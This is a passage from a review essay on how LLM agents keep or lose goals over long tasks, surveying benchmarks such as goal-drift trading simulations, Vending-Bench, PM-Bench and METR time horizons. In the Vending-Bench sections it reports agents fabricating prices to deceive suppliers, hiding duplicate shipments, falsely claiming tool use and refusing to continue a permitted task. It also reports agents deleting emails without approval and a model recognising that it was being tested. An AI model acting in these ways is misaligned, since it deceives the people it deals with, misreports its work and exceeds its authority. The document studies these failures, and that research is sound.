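Newer models mostly withstand this kind of pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the trading simulation with GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, testing the last two with and without written reasoning. Apart from minor fluctuations, none drifted from the profit goal over 30 quarters, while the older GPT-4o mini did.

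The researchers scored each quarter separately, so that an agent could recover from a lapse. With S_t invested in line with the goal, M_t invested against it and a total budget of B_t, the score is

GD_t = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S_t − M_t) / B_t

It is 0 if the whole budget serves the goal and 1 if the whole budget works against it.

The next experiment tested context independence. Each newer model was given a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, presented as the history so far, and continued it for ten quarters. The system prompt still assigned the same goal, and the pressure continued. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure when they started afresh, now followed GPT-4o mini and generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the correct goal but pursued it poorly. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently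 kept to the goal.

In a harder version, each newer model inherited a history in which GPT-4o mini had pursued low emissions for 32 quarters and should then have switched to profit. The newer model took over ten quarters after the switch was due. Only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to zero drift within the next ten quarters. Most of the others recognised that the goal was now profit and invested each new budget accordingly, but kept the old environmental stocks. Like the agents that went back and forth on the grid, they didn't fully act on the information they had.

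Perrier and Bennett's worry is justified for several models, because the same instruction led to different behaviour when the history changed. But GPT-5.1 didn't show this sensitivity, even though it works from its context like the others, so the sensitivity can't be an unavoidable result of how agents work.

The experiment is also harsher than a pure test of context independence, which would change only irrelevant text. A manager taking over a portfolio has some reason to consider the previous manager's decisions, and here those decisions appeared in the context as the model's own. Ambiguous instructions also caused part of the inherited drift. When the prompt explicitly told the agent to use its entire budget, including stocks it already held, GPT-5-mini went from imperfect to perfect adherence, though most other models improved little.

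Menon and colleagues also had each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then kept the history but replaced the profit goal in the system prompt with one of low emissions, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched reliably only with written reasoning. Without it, Claude kept pursuing profit, as did Qwen3-235B.

Ranking instructions correctly and resisting drift from an inherited history seem to be separate abilities. The researchers tested the first by putting a user message that demanded low emissions directly after a system prompt that demanded profit. Both GPT-5 models followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, even though it readily inherited drift. The Gemini models usually followed the user, even though they had coped better with inherited histories.

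Inherited drift was much weaker in a simulated emergency room. The agent was assigned to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Administrators urged it to put the sickest first, and critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step. Most of the newer models kept to the assigned order, so persistence isn't always desirable. When they took over a drifted queue under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still departed noticeably from the assigned order. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio. They ran each of these tests only five times.

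### Keeping count to a hundred

The fund manager's instruction stays the same from one quarter to the next. An instruction to collect 100 examples is harder to follow because the agent must also know how many it already has. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, define quantitative goal persistence as working until an outside checker has confirmed at least N different valid items. If D_t is the set of distinct items that the agent has submitted by step t, and V(x) = 1 when the checker accepts item x, the job is complete only when

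|{x ∈ D_t : V(x) = 1}| ≥ N

Submitting an item twice doesn't raise the count, and nor does announcing that the job is done.

Their benchmark, PushBench, has two main kinds of task. In the search tasks, the agent looks through one of three open-source projects for 10 to 100 items that fit a description. In the work tasks, it completes 3 to 20 small jobs, such as checking a data file or repairing a file's metadata. The researchers kept the individual items fairly easy so that most failures would reflect a lack of persistence rather than a lack of skill.

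The experiments varied the controller, the part of the harness that carries out the model's actions. A standard controller carries out every action the model requests. A gated controller also prevents the agent from finishing before it reaches the target. A tracking controller adds a record of progress. In the search tasks, it removes duplicate submissions and, if the model requests a page of results it has already seen, fetches the next new page instead. In the work tasks, it steers the model back to the first unfinished job.

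| Controller | Success on search tasks | Success on work tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3–31% | 0% |
| Gated | 3–47% | 0% |
| Tracking | 69–78% | 25–50% |
| Standard, with a general-purpose memory system | 0–72% | 4–50% |

The ranges cover three models, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, and two software frameworks or memory systems for each. Nearly nine in ten of GPT-4.1 mini's search submissions were duplicates with the standard controller. With tracking, the model completed 72% of the search tasks, the same as the larger GPT-4.1. Gating helped much less, because an agent that can't stop can still submit the same items until it runs out of steps.

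In these results, persistence comes from the model and the controller together. This fits the whole-system view, which counts Otto's notebook as part of his memory. But Otto chooses to open his notebook, while the tracking controller intervenes whether or not the model calls it and overrides some of the model's choices.

The controller also did part of the collecting, in addition to keeping records. In a test of its components with GPT-4.1, keeping a record of which pages the agent had searched raised success to 44%. The full controller reached 72% because it could also use documents that had turned up earlier but that the agent hadn't submitted. This kind of controller also needs a checker that can judge each item as the work proceeds, and many jobs don't have one.

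The memory systems are better evidence of what a model can do on its own, because they supply information without enforcing anything. One of them records the agent's past actions, searches and submissions. With either system, GPT-4.1 mini completed at most 6% of the search tasks, but GPT-5.4 completed 72%, about as many as with the tracking controller. A strong model can apparently use an ordinary record to keep working.

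Cai and colleagues also tested two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4. Each succeeded on seven of nine search tasks with a target of 50, but on only three of nine with a target of 100, even though both agents could look up the verified count at any time. Telling them to keep a checklist of accepted, rejected and remaining items did not change these success rates. The average number of valid items was still high when the target was 100, which suggests that some of the failures were near misses.

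### A simulated year with a vending machine

PushBench tasks last at most 180 steps in the main experiments. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had an agent run a simulated vending machine for up to 2,000 messages. The agent started with $500, ordered stock by email, set prices and paid a fee of $2 a day. It could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history and anything it looked up in its notes.

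Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but it sold nothing in its worst run. Runs usually went wrong when the agent tried to restock the machine on the morning of the delivery date in a supplier's email, before the goods had arrived. Waiting until later in the day would have solved the problem.

In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime, and refused to continue its mission each time it was reminded. In its worst run, o3-mini repeatedly wrote that it would use a tool without doing so, for about 1,300 messages. Both agents had mistaken goods in transit for goods delivered, and the error affected everything they did afterwards.

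Backlund and Petersson asked whether agents broke down because their memory had filled up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory filled up after 51 days on average, but its sales continued until day 102. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling on day 8, before its memory filled up on day 32. Across nine models, the correlation between when memory filled up and when sales stopped was only 0.167.

This is good evidence that a growing context wasn't the main cause, but weaker evidence against forgetting, because old messages drop out only once the memory is full, and for seven of the nine models sales stopped after that point. A separate experiment gives better evidence against forgetting. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory and better with a smaller one, the opposite of what we'd expect if losing old messages were the problem.

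Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of the test, lasts a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. It adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds, but also better tools for notes and reminders. GPT-6 Astra has the highest listed score, an average final bank balance of $15,515. In the original test, every model used its tools much less after about 120 days. Andon Labs reports that the best models now use their tools at a steady rate all year.

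Some agents were still pursuing profit late in the year, using dishonest means. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 sent a new supplier a list of prices on day 200 that it claimed its previous distributor had charged. It had made them up by multiplying the real prices by about 0.79. In its own notes, Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537, and Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235.

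An agent can finish a vending test with a low balance and still have kept its goal. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a November article in the Chinese outlet 新智元, relays Andon Labs' report that Claude Fable 5.2 knew it was taking the test and remembered details from the paper about the test. It suspected that its trading partners were fake. It bargained weakly, placed orders too small for wholesale prices, and came twelfth. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, likewise notes that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

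Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's result. If the best agents stay coherent throughout, most of that gap must come from how well they trade. Running a vending machine is also a forgiving test of persistence because each day's sales and deliveries prompt the agent to think about the business. An agent gets no such daily reminders of an intention that matters only on one later day.

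### Losing the goal, or losing what it refers to

An agent that fails to renew the right security certificate on Friday may have dropped the plan, or it may have kept the plan but chosen the certificate for the wrong website. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) calls the first failure "commitment drift" and the second "binding drift". In binding drift, the goal and its object are both in the context, but the agent fails to connect them.

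Arjmandi built an agent for simple interactive games in which the model only makes proposals. An ordinary program, the Executive, decides what counts as true and keeps the current plan in a store outside the model. A second mechanism repeatedly presents each goal together with the objects it concerns. Arjmandi could switch off either mechanism. In every condition, the program computed the plan that the full system would have made, kept it hidden from the agent, and compared the agent's actions with it. An action counted as abandonment if it matched neither the planned move nor the planned target, and as a binding error if it was the planned move on the wrong object.

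The abandonment rate was 0 whenever the plan store was on, with or without the other mechanism. Switching off only the plan store raised the rate to 1 but left binding errors at 0. Arjmandi concludes that goal drift is at least two failures that need different repairs.

The distinction is useful, but the experiment gives it little support. With the store off, the agent never saw the secret plan, so it couldn't have abandoned that plan in the ordinary sense. The score shows only that the agent didn't arrive at the same plan independently. Binding errors stayed at 0 partly because the program determined which object an action had hit and caught wrong hits before they could affect the agent's beliefs. The main result comes from three runs per condition on one game, and one of the three runs without the store produced no score. The agent never completed a level in 52 runs, although Arjmandi's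 claims are about the mechanism rather than success.

The trading studies may contain a better example of a binding failure. Some agents put new money into profitable stocks but kept their old environmental ones. They knew the goal and could see their holdings, but they applied the goal only to new purchases.

### Forgetting or following a pattern

An agent might drift because an instruction influences it less as more text comes between them, in which case the amount of intervening text should matter most. But if it drifts because its context fills up with examples of other behaviour, which it then continues, the content of that text should matter more. Arike and colleagues tested these explanations by altering the history between the original instruction and the last ten quarters.

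| Change to the history | Forgetting predicts | Pattern-following predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace it with one repeated token, at the same length | Drift remains | Drift mostly disappears | Much less drift, except in Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell |
| Replace the agent's own replies with random text | Drift depends on length, not content | The agent copies the random text more as examples accumulate | More drift as examples accumulated |
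| Delete it, but keep the instruction and portfolio | Drift falls | Drift falls | No rise in drift with the length of the temporary phase |
| Swap in another model's history | Little change | Drift moves towards the other model's level | It did, but few differences were statistically significant |

These results favour pattern-following, though less clearly than the table suggests. One token repeated thousands of times may be easier to ignore than real trading records. In the random-text test, an agent that copies the nonsense can't call its tools, so it gets the maximum drift score without pursuing any rival goal. Arike and colleagues call that result only suggestive. The test that deletes the history removes both the distance and the examples, so it can't separate the two explanations. It does rule out a third explanation, that agents drift because their portfolios have become complicated.

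The results of swapping histories are ambiguous too. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's history, possibly because that history gave it better behaviour to copy. But the history could also have contained more reminders of the original goal, which would help an agent that loses track of it.

Menon and colleagues' results are harder to explain by forgetting, because many of their agents stated the right goal and still acted partly on the old one. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued to seek profit after the researchers had replaced that instruction, so the record of their own trades must have been enough to keep them pursuing the old goal. The two causes can also work together, because an agent that retains its instruction only weakly has little to rely on except its record.

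Agents do literally forget instructions that leave the context. In nearly every case where the agent deleted emails without approval, it had lost the approval rule during compaction. The trading experiments could not produce this failure because the system prompt stayed in context throughout.

The two causes have different remedies. Restating the goal or keeping more of the history would help an agent that forgets. An agent that follows patterns may do better with less history, as in the trading runs where the researchers cleared the context but kept the instruction. Suppose an agent puts off preparing for Friday's certificate renewal several times during the database work. A summary that includes the instruction to renew on Friday but omits the postponements would guard against both forgetting the renewal and continuing to postpone the preparation.

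## Whether agents plan for anything besides the task in hand

To renew Friday's certificate, the agent must remember an errand that its database work doesn't require. Psychologists use the term prospective memory for the ability to carry out an earlier intention at the right time while busy with something else. An agent could also form an aim that nobody gave it, and researchers look for this by leaving agents without a task.

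### Events, clocks and the Virtual Week

Psychologists distinguish event-based from time-based prospective memory. Passing on a message when a colleague walks in is event-based, because her arrival can bring the message to mind. Taking a pill at nine in the evening is time-based. Nothing has to happen at nine to remind the person, so they must think to check the clock. Time-based tasks are therefore closer to detached thought, although the clock becomes a cue once they look at it.

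Remembering an errand is also different from knowing that it is due. Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, describe a user who wants an agent to share some slides after approval. A discussion of revisions may remind the agent of the slides, but the agent should still wait for approval.

The psychologists Rendell and Craik introduced a test called Virtual Week in 2000 to study how ageing affects the ability to remember to do planned tasks. It resembles a board game in which players go through the ordinary activities of a week and must remember errands along the way. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts it into a text-based test for agents.

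### A simulated week of errands

PM-Bench covers seven days in 80 steps. At each step, the agent reads a short scene, such as making breakfast, and picks one of three everyday activities to move the day along. It also sees a menu of other actions and may choose any number of them, or none. At breakfast the menu might offer taking an antibiotic, finishing an intake form and picking up a grocery bag. Only the antibiotic is due. The form is due later, and other entries are lures that are never due.

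The week has 81 scored errands, and about two-thirds of them depend on events. The agent learns of seven of the errands on one day and must do them on a later day. Eleven updates cancel, reschedule or replace earlier errands. The agent must ask to see the time or any of ten other sources of information, such as email and a parcel tracker.

Liu and Gabriel score each agent with F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false actions. TP is the number of due actions the agent takes, FP the number of actions it takes that aren't due, and FN the number of due actions it misses:

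F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose three errands are due: sending a budget note, joining a call and checking in with a manager. An agent that does only the first two scores 4 / (4 + 0 + 1) = 0.8. An agent that does all three and two others that aren't due scores 6 / (6 + 2 + 0) = 0.75. An agent that sends the note, does one thing that isn't due and misses the other two errands scores 2 / (2 + 1 + 2) = 0.4. The benchmark adds up the counts for the whole week before applying the formula.

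Liu and Gabriel tested eight models in eight configurations. Some agents kept a to-do list. Others received a "heartbeat", a periodic reminder to check the hidden sources, which either came automatically or could be switched on by the agent. In the multi-agent configuration, three specialist agents suggested what to check and do, and a coordinator decided. The two voting configurations reused the specialists' suggestions but replaced the coordinator with a vote.

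| Configuration | Average F1 | False actions, all models | Checks of hidden sources, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 60.0% | 199 | 106 |
| With a to-do list | 62.8% | 134 | 118 |
| With optional heartbeat | 65.1% | 178 | 130 |
| With hourly heartbeat | 56.6% | 422 | 172 |
| With half-hourly heartbeat | 57.8% | 489 | 203 |
| Specialists and coordinator | 45.2% | 273 | 1,661 |
| Specialists, majority vote | 37.2% | 655 | 1,661 |
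| Specialists, unanimous vote | 35.3% | 279 | 1,661 |

The paper's abstract attributes the best score, 65.1%, to an agent running GPT-5.4. According to the detailed results, 65.1% is the average of all eight models with the optional heartbeat, and GPT-5.4 alone scored 79.1% with it. GPT-5.3-Codex did almost as well, at 78.9%, with no aids. The smallest model, Qwen3-8B, went from 42.0% to 71.9% with the optional heartbeat, while the larger Qwen3-32B did slightly worse with it.

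The agents did worst when they had to look for the cue themselves. With the optional heartbeat, they completed 54.7% of the errands that required checking the clock but only 10.0% of those that depended on other hidden sources. The specialists checked hidden sources at least eight times as often as any single-agent configuration, yet completed only 5.0% of the errands that depended on those other hidden sources. No configuration completed more than half of the errands carried over from an earlier day.

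These scores may overstate how well the agents could remember an errand unaided. The menu lists pending errands by name, so an agent that had forgotten the antibiotic would read about it again at breakfast. The agent still has to recognise when the errand is due, but that is only part of prospective memory. The hidden sources aren't a pure test of detachment either, because "finish the intake form" could prompt an agent to check the appointment portal. Liu and Gabriel report no scores for people playing the same week.

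Bei and colleagues tried to improve agents' scores with an external store of intentions. The store records each intention's aim, any condition for acting on it, whether it recurs, and the messages it came from. At every step, the model decides whether to act, wait or look for more information, and the system removes a one-off intention once the agent has acted on it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 52.2% on PM-Bench without added memory and 76.0% with this system.

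The paper's own tests suggest that remembering contributed little to the gain. When the system discarded its stored intentions at every new event, Sonnet's score fell by only about two points. The menu and the earlier conversation may have made the store partly redundant. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, rereading the original messages about an errand before acting mattered more. Without this step, the score fell by more than eight points and false alarms more than doubled. Feedback on the system's decisions after each simulated day probably helped too.

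Ordinary memory systems, which look up past text that resembles the current situation, sometimes made false alarms worse. In one case, the agent had to call an insurance desk at a set time. Two such systems retrieved this task when something related came up and proposed calling too early. After the user cancelled the call, one of them proposed it again.

### Answering a question and raising a warning

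Users often mention something that will matter later without asking for a reminder. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passenger who says that a cello is in the trunk of the taxi. The conversation moves on, and when the passenger later writes, "I've arrived," a helpful model would mention the cello.

TriggerBench contains 1,265 tasks of this kind, including some in which a programmer disables a security check for testing and later prepares to release the software. Zhang and colleagues kept a task only if a strong model could solve it from the two relevant messages alone and the final message didn't give the answer away. In some versions, the final message also contains an unrelated request. In others, the user has already dealt with the problem, so the model should say nothing about it.

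With its reasoning set to high, GPT-5.2 gave the right warning in 98% of the basic tasks and 92% of those with an extra request. But when no warning was needed, it responded correctly only 44% of the time, compared with 83% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o gave the right warning in only 63% of the basic tasks and 22% of those with an extra request. As with PM-Bench, counting only missed warnings would have favoured a model that warns about everything.

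For many tasks, the researchers also ended the same conversation with a direct question, such as where the cello was. GPT-4o answered at least 98% of these questions correctly, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens. Without the question, it gave the correct warning over 90% of the time when the context contained only the relevant messages, but under 40% of the time at 100,000 tokens. The model could still find the fact when asked, so losing the information can't explain the missing warnings.

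Long conversations reduced performance much less when the final message resembled the earlier one. In tasks about rules that users had set for themselves, the final message usually repeated a word from the rule, and the rate of correct warnings stayed near 90% at 100,000 tokens. In three other groups of tasks, more than 94% of the message pairs shared no content words, and performance fell much further. The groups differ in other ways too, but this is what we'd expect if models recall earlier facts mostly when something in the latest text resembles them, which would fit the prompt-bound view.

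In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues placed a mathematics competition problem between the fact and the final message. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, worked through it, and its reasoning stayed in the context. The model then gave about 76% of the warnings after attempts of roughly 3,000 tokens, but about 40% after attempts of roughly 50,000. Among attempts of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, it gave 47% of the warnings when its answer was correct and 38% when it was wrong.

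The researchers suggest that these rates measure how much reasoning capacity the model has to spare. A person might be too tired after a long struggle with a problem to remember the cello, but a model doesn't tire. It has also finished the problem by the time the final message arrives, so only the text of its reasoning is left to affect what it does next. Failed solutions may instead contain more confusing text, or the problems the model fails may differ from the others in some relevant way.

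### What a reminder supplies

A model can fail to carry out an intention even within a single answer. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) gave three models prompts with a formatting instruction, such as writing in capitals or ending with a set phrase, then added trivia questions, mathematics problems or an article to summarise. According to the abstract, the extra work reduced compliance by 2–21%. The detailed results show drops of 1.1 to 19.5 percentage points, and each model did worst with five mathematics problems.

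Adding one mathematics problem reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's compliance with instructions to end on a set phrase by 50 points. The three models almost always avoided forbidden words. A ban on a word applies at every step of the answer, whereas a closing phrase matters only once, after the model has written hundreds of tokens about something else. Each type of instruction had only six prompts, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain.

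Mittal then put the formatting instruction under a prominent heading and ended the prompt with a reminder to follow it. Compliance rose to 90–100%, but the new prompts also left out the original writing assignment, such as an essay, so the models had less to do. Another experiment gave the models one to five formatting instructions at once and varied only the closing reminder. On average, the reminder raised compliance by just 1.7 to 5.8 points, depending on the model, and in some conditions it lowered compliance. The experiment was small, but it suggests that the reminder accounts for only part of the recovery.

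If a reminder restores an action, the model must have had the instruction in its context and been able to follow it, but needed a prompt to do so at the right moment. By Gärdenfors's definition, the prompted action is cued, so it isn't evidence of detachment. The failure without the reminder is evidence against detachment, but it isn't conclusive, since people who can plan also forget things and set alarms.

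Acting on a request made well in advance is better evidence of a lasting intention. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on tasks that involved keeping track of changes, such as an object left in a trunk. The model gave 57.4% of the warnings when the user had only mentioned the fact, and all of them when the user had also asked at that point for a heads-up. With 40,000 tokens of conversation, the request raised the rate from 31.5% to 80.6%. The final message was the same with or without the request, so the improvement didn't come from a stronger cue at the moment of action.

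GPT-4.1 could therefore keep an intention the user had given it, but was much worse at forming one from a passing remark. In the certificate example, the engineer's explicit instruction should help. But a week of database text contains little that resembles a certificate, and nothing in it shows that Friday has arrived. With a timer set on Monday, the agent would not have to notice the right moment itself.

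### Leaving agents alone

Giving an agent no task tests more directly whether it can form aims of its own. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI three times each. Each run had ten cycles, and the agent ended each cycle by writing a note to itself for the next. It could store memories and write to a human operator, who normally wrote only in reply. It couldn't run programs or affect anything outside the experiment.

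Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three groups. In seven, the agent set itself a project and worked on it cycle after cycle. In four, it experimented on itself, for example by trying to predict its own next action. In the other seven, it wrote philosophy about its own nature. All the GPT-5 and o3 runs fell into the first group, and all the Claude Opus 4.1 runs fell into the third.

One o3 agent started by studying how ants find food, though nobody had mentioned ants to it. Ants mark good routes with scent, and programmers have copied the method to search for short paths. The agent proposed adding a negative scent to mark bad routes, worked out the mathematics and drew up a three-cycle schedule for a simulation. It wrote the program but couldn't run it. In the last cycle, it found four mistakes by tracing through the code. The agent was planning several cycles ahead for an aim the operator hadn't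 chosen, and it used its notes and memories to carry the plan from one cycle to the next.

Other agents do very little when left alone. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) placed agents built on ten different models in folders of simulated records from a city, a hospital, a college and an environmental monitoring service. The folders contained unfinished work, such as reviews awaiting a decision and gaps in the data. Nothing changed during a run unless the agent changed it, so no new messages or files arrived to prompt the agent.

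The prompts in the open-ended runs were "Do what you want.", "Explore the environment and decide what to do." and "You have no assigned task." The agents read the records in 96.9% of these runs but produced a document or a task of their own in only 18.7%. Most kept reading until they ran out of steps. When the researchers asked for a short summary of the files instead, the agents produced something in 86.0% of runs.

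Across nine of the models, agents mentioned at least one piece of unfinished business in 72% of open-ended runs but worked on one in only 4.3%. In about a third of all open-ended runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction. It had no way to contact anyone, so some agents may have been inactive because they wanted permission, not because they lacked ideas.

Output alone is a poor measure of initiative. Apertus-8B, a small model, produced something in 90% of its open-ended runs, but in more than half of them it wrote only generic filler. Most of the models tested were small, or old by late 2026. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 only with a prompt telling it to see what needed doing. It worked on a pending problem in 87% of its runs, but in 35% it also wrote a file that contradicted the records.

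In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) built an agent on a small model, Qwen3-4B, and had it propose a new task at the start of each run. It chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker and several programs that recognise square numbers. If it didn't record that it had finished a task, it often proposed the same one again. When a user asked for more novelty, it complied in the next run but didn't save the request, so the effect soon disappeared.

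### Where the aims come from

In the talk slides *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2026) says of the experiment that "whatever emerges comes from the model". The aims could instead come from the prompt and the training, which have different implications for detachment. The prompt is part of the present situation, so any aim it suggests is cued. Training happened long before, and people's aims also draw on what they have learned. An aim taken from training could therefore still be an example of what Danón calls lean spontaneous recombination, if nothing in the situation prompted it.

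Szeider's experiment gave agents no specific task, but the prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to "proactively choose what to explore", so exploration was itself a kind of assignment. The operator sometimes added to it. When one Gemini 2.5 Pro agent asked about its purpose, the operator said the experiment was meant to observe "what emerges" when an agent can investigate freely. The agent then chose emergence as its first subject.

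Both experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4. With Szeider's prompt, it pursued an inquiry in all three runs. With Kozachek and Srivastava's short prompts, it produced a document or a task of its own in 32.2% of runs with records and in 10.7% of runs in a nearly empty folder. The setups and measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the activity in Szeider's runs depended on the invitation to explore. Similarly, Nachkov and colleagues' agent looked through its files only when the prompt encouraged it to be curious, and then it often reread the same ones.

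Prompts can also discourage initiative. In *OpenLife* (2026), a project that let agents live in an open online world, self-initiated activity stayed low at first. The standard prompt for these agents included the words "You have no independent goals". An idle agent may be following its instructions, so its idleness doesn't prove that the underlying model can't form goals.

Developers sometimes design the harness to prompt an agent to start tasks the user didn't assign. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that chooses its own tasks once the user has been away for more than 30 minutes. The harness sends it a message about the absence, and the agent selects from built-in routines for inspection and self-improvement. The developers therefore determine both when the agent chooses a task and which options it has.

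Training probably explains much of what agents choose when invited to choose something. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 consistently did different things with the same prompt, so the prompt can't explain the difference. Szeider used settings that allowed little randomness, which would make repeated runs more alike, but Grok 4 showed all three patterns even with the randomness setting at zero. Szeider considers training on human writing the most plausible explanation. The later slides describe training bias as "one competing explanation, not a proof of absence", though that reply concerns whether models have experiences, not whether their aims are spontaneous.

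The tasks that Nachkov and colleagues' agent chose also appear to reflect its training, since calculators and prime-number checkers are common programming exercises. In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2026) compared such choices with people's by giving 176 people and GPT-4o lists of objects in a room and asking for activities to pass the time. When the room contained another person, 58% of the activities people proposed involved more than one player, compared with 29% of GPT-4o's.

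About a third of the human activities concerned relaxation or the household, compared with 3–5% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o more often suggested music, writing and other mental pursuits. People who highly valued openness to change proposed activities that raters found more novel. Giving GPT-4o each participant's values and thinking style didn't reproduce the human pattern, though raters found its activities more novel and more fun overall. The experiment shows that the model's aims differ from people's, but it can't show that people's aims were more spontaneous, because the researchers asked both the people and the model for ideas.

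*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and language models choose goals over time. In its game, players repeatedly pick one of six potions and try to discover its recipe. Some recipes help with others, and a surprise test at the end covers all six. The 175 people explored and learned gradually, each in their own way. Most of the five models either kept returning to a potion they had already solved or performed poorly, and repeated runs of the same model were much alike.

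The surprise test makes this result somewhat relevant to planning for the future. Nobody told the players that they would need the other recipes, so a player who learned them anyway was better prepared for a need that hadn't yet arisen. People may have explored out of interest rather than for later use. Still, a model that repeats its one success learns little it could use in a different situation.

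*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that agents explore at random, without curiosity. More randomness makes a model's choices more varied but gives it no reason to investigate one thing over another. In the paper's account, a curious agent would predict how its surroundings respond to its actions, improve those predictions, and look where it expected to learn most. It would also keep what it learned beyond a single context. Curiosity is a stricter requirement than detachment, since someone can think about an absent problem out of duty or worry.

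The evidence so far favours the view that the prompt gives an agent the occasion to form an aim, while training largely determines which aim it forms. The o3 agent's work on ants fits this view well, because the prompt led it to look for a subject but contained nothing related to the one it chose. The best candidates for unprompted aims are the few agents in Kozachek and Srivastava's study that did useful work after being told only "You have no assigned task", though even they had just read files full of unfinished work.

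None of these experiments tested whether an agent would interrupt the database migration to ask what else was about to expire, because their agents had no other job to interrupt. Kozachek and Srivastava's runs with an assigned summary come closest, since those agents had both a task and a folder of unsolved problems. Half of them never opened the records where they could have found the problems.

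## What the growing length of completed tasks shows about planning

Agents often do little without an assignment, but the tasks they can complete when given one are getting longer every year. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has measured this growth by how many hours the tasks take skilled people. The growth may mean that agents plan further ahead, but it could also come from making fewer mistakes per step.

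### From human times to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the time people need for each task. METR hires specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to complete each task as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours.

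Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They report that about four people typically attempted each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human times and used an expert's figure instead.

METR then runs an agent six times on each task, and a program marks each run as a success or a failure. To predict a model's probability of success p on a task with human time t, METR fits a logistic curve:

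log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

A higher α means a more capable model, and a higher β means that success falls faster as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). At p = 0.8 the left side is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 2^(1.39/β).

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

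### Tasks with and without a checkable answer

In January, METR (2026) estimated that the longest time horizons doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. By November they were doubling about every 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. That is roughly tenfold growth a year, up from less than fourfold. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

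METR needed harder tasks because the best models it tested could already complete nearly all of the old ones. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) estimates Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The old set had few very long tasks, and many of the human completion times for those tasks were guesses.

Models do worse when success depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review report on METR's new tests. Models had to design evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

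Training is probably part of the reason. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for successful attempts, which is easy when a program can check the answer and hard when success takes months to confirm. Epoch AI, a research group, likewise found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics. The work of Epoch's own staff was harder for models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real Epoch tasks, and none met the standard for an employee.

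These weaker results matter for planning because an agent can't run a quick test to see whether METR will find an evaluation useful. It has to anticipate what the researchers will need. Agents that rely on feedback more than foresight would do badly here, but so would agents that know too little about METR's work.

### How small errors add up

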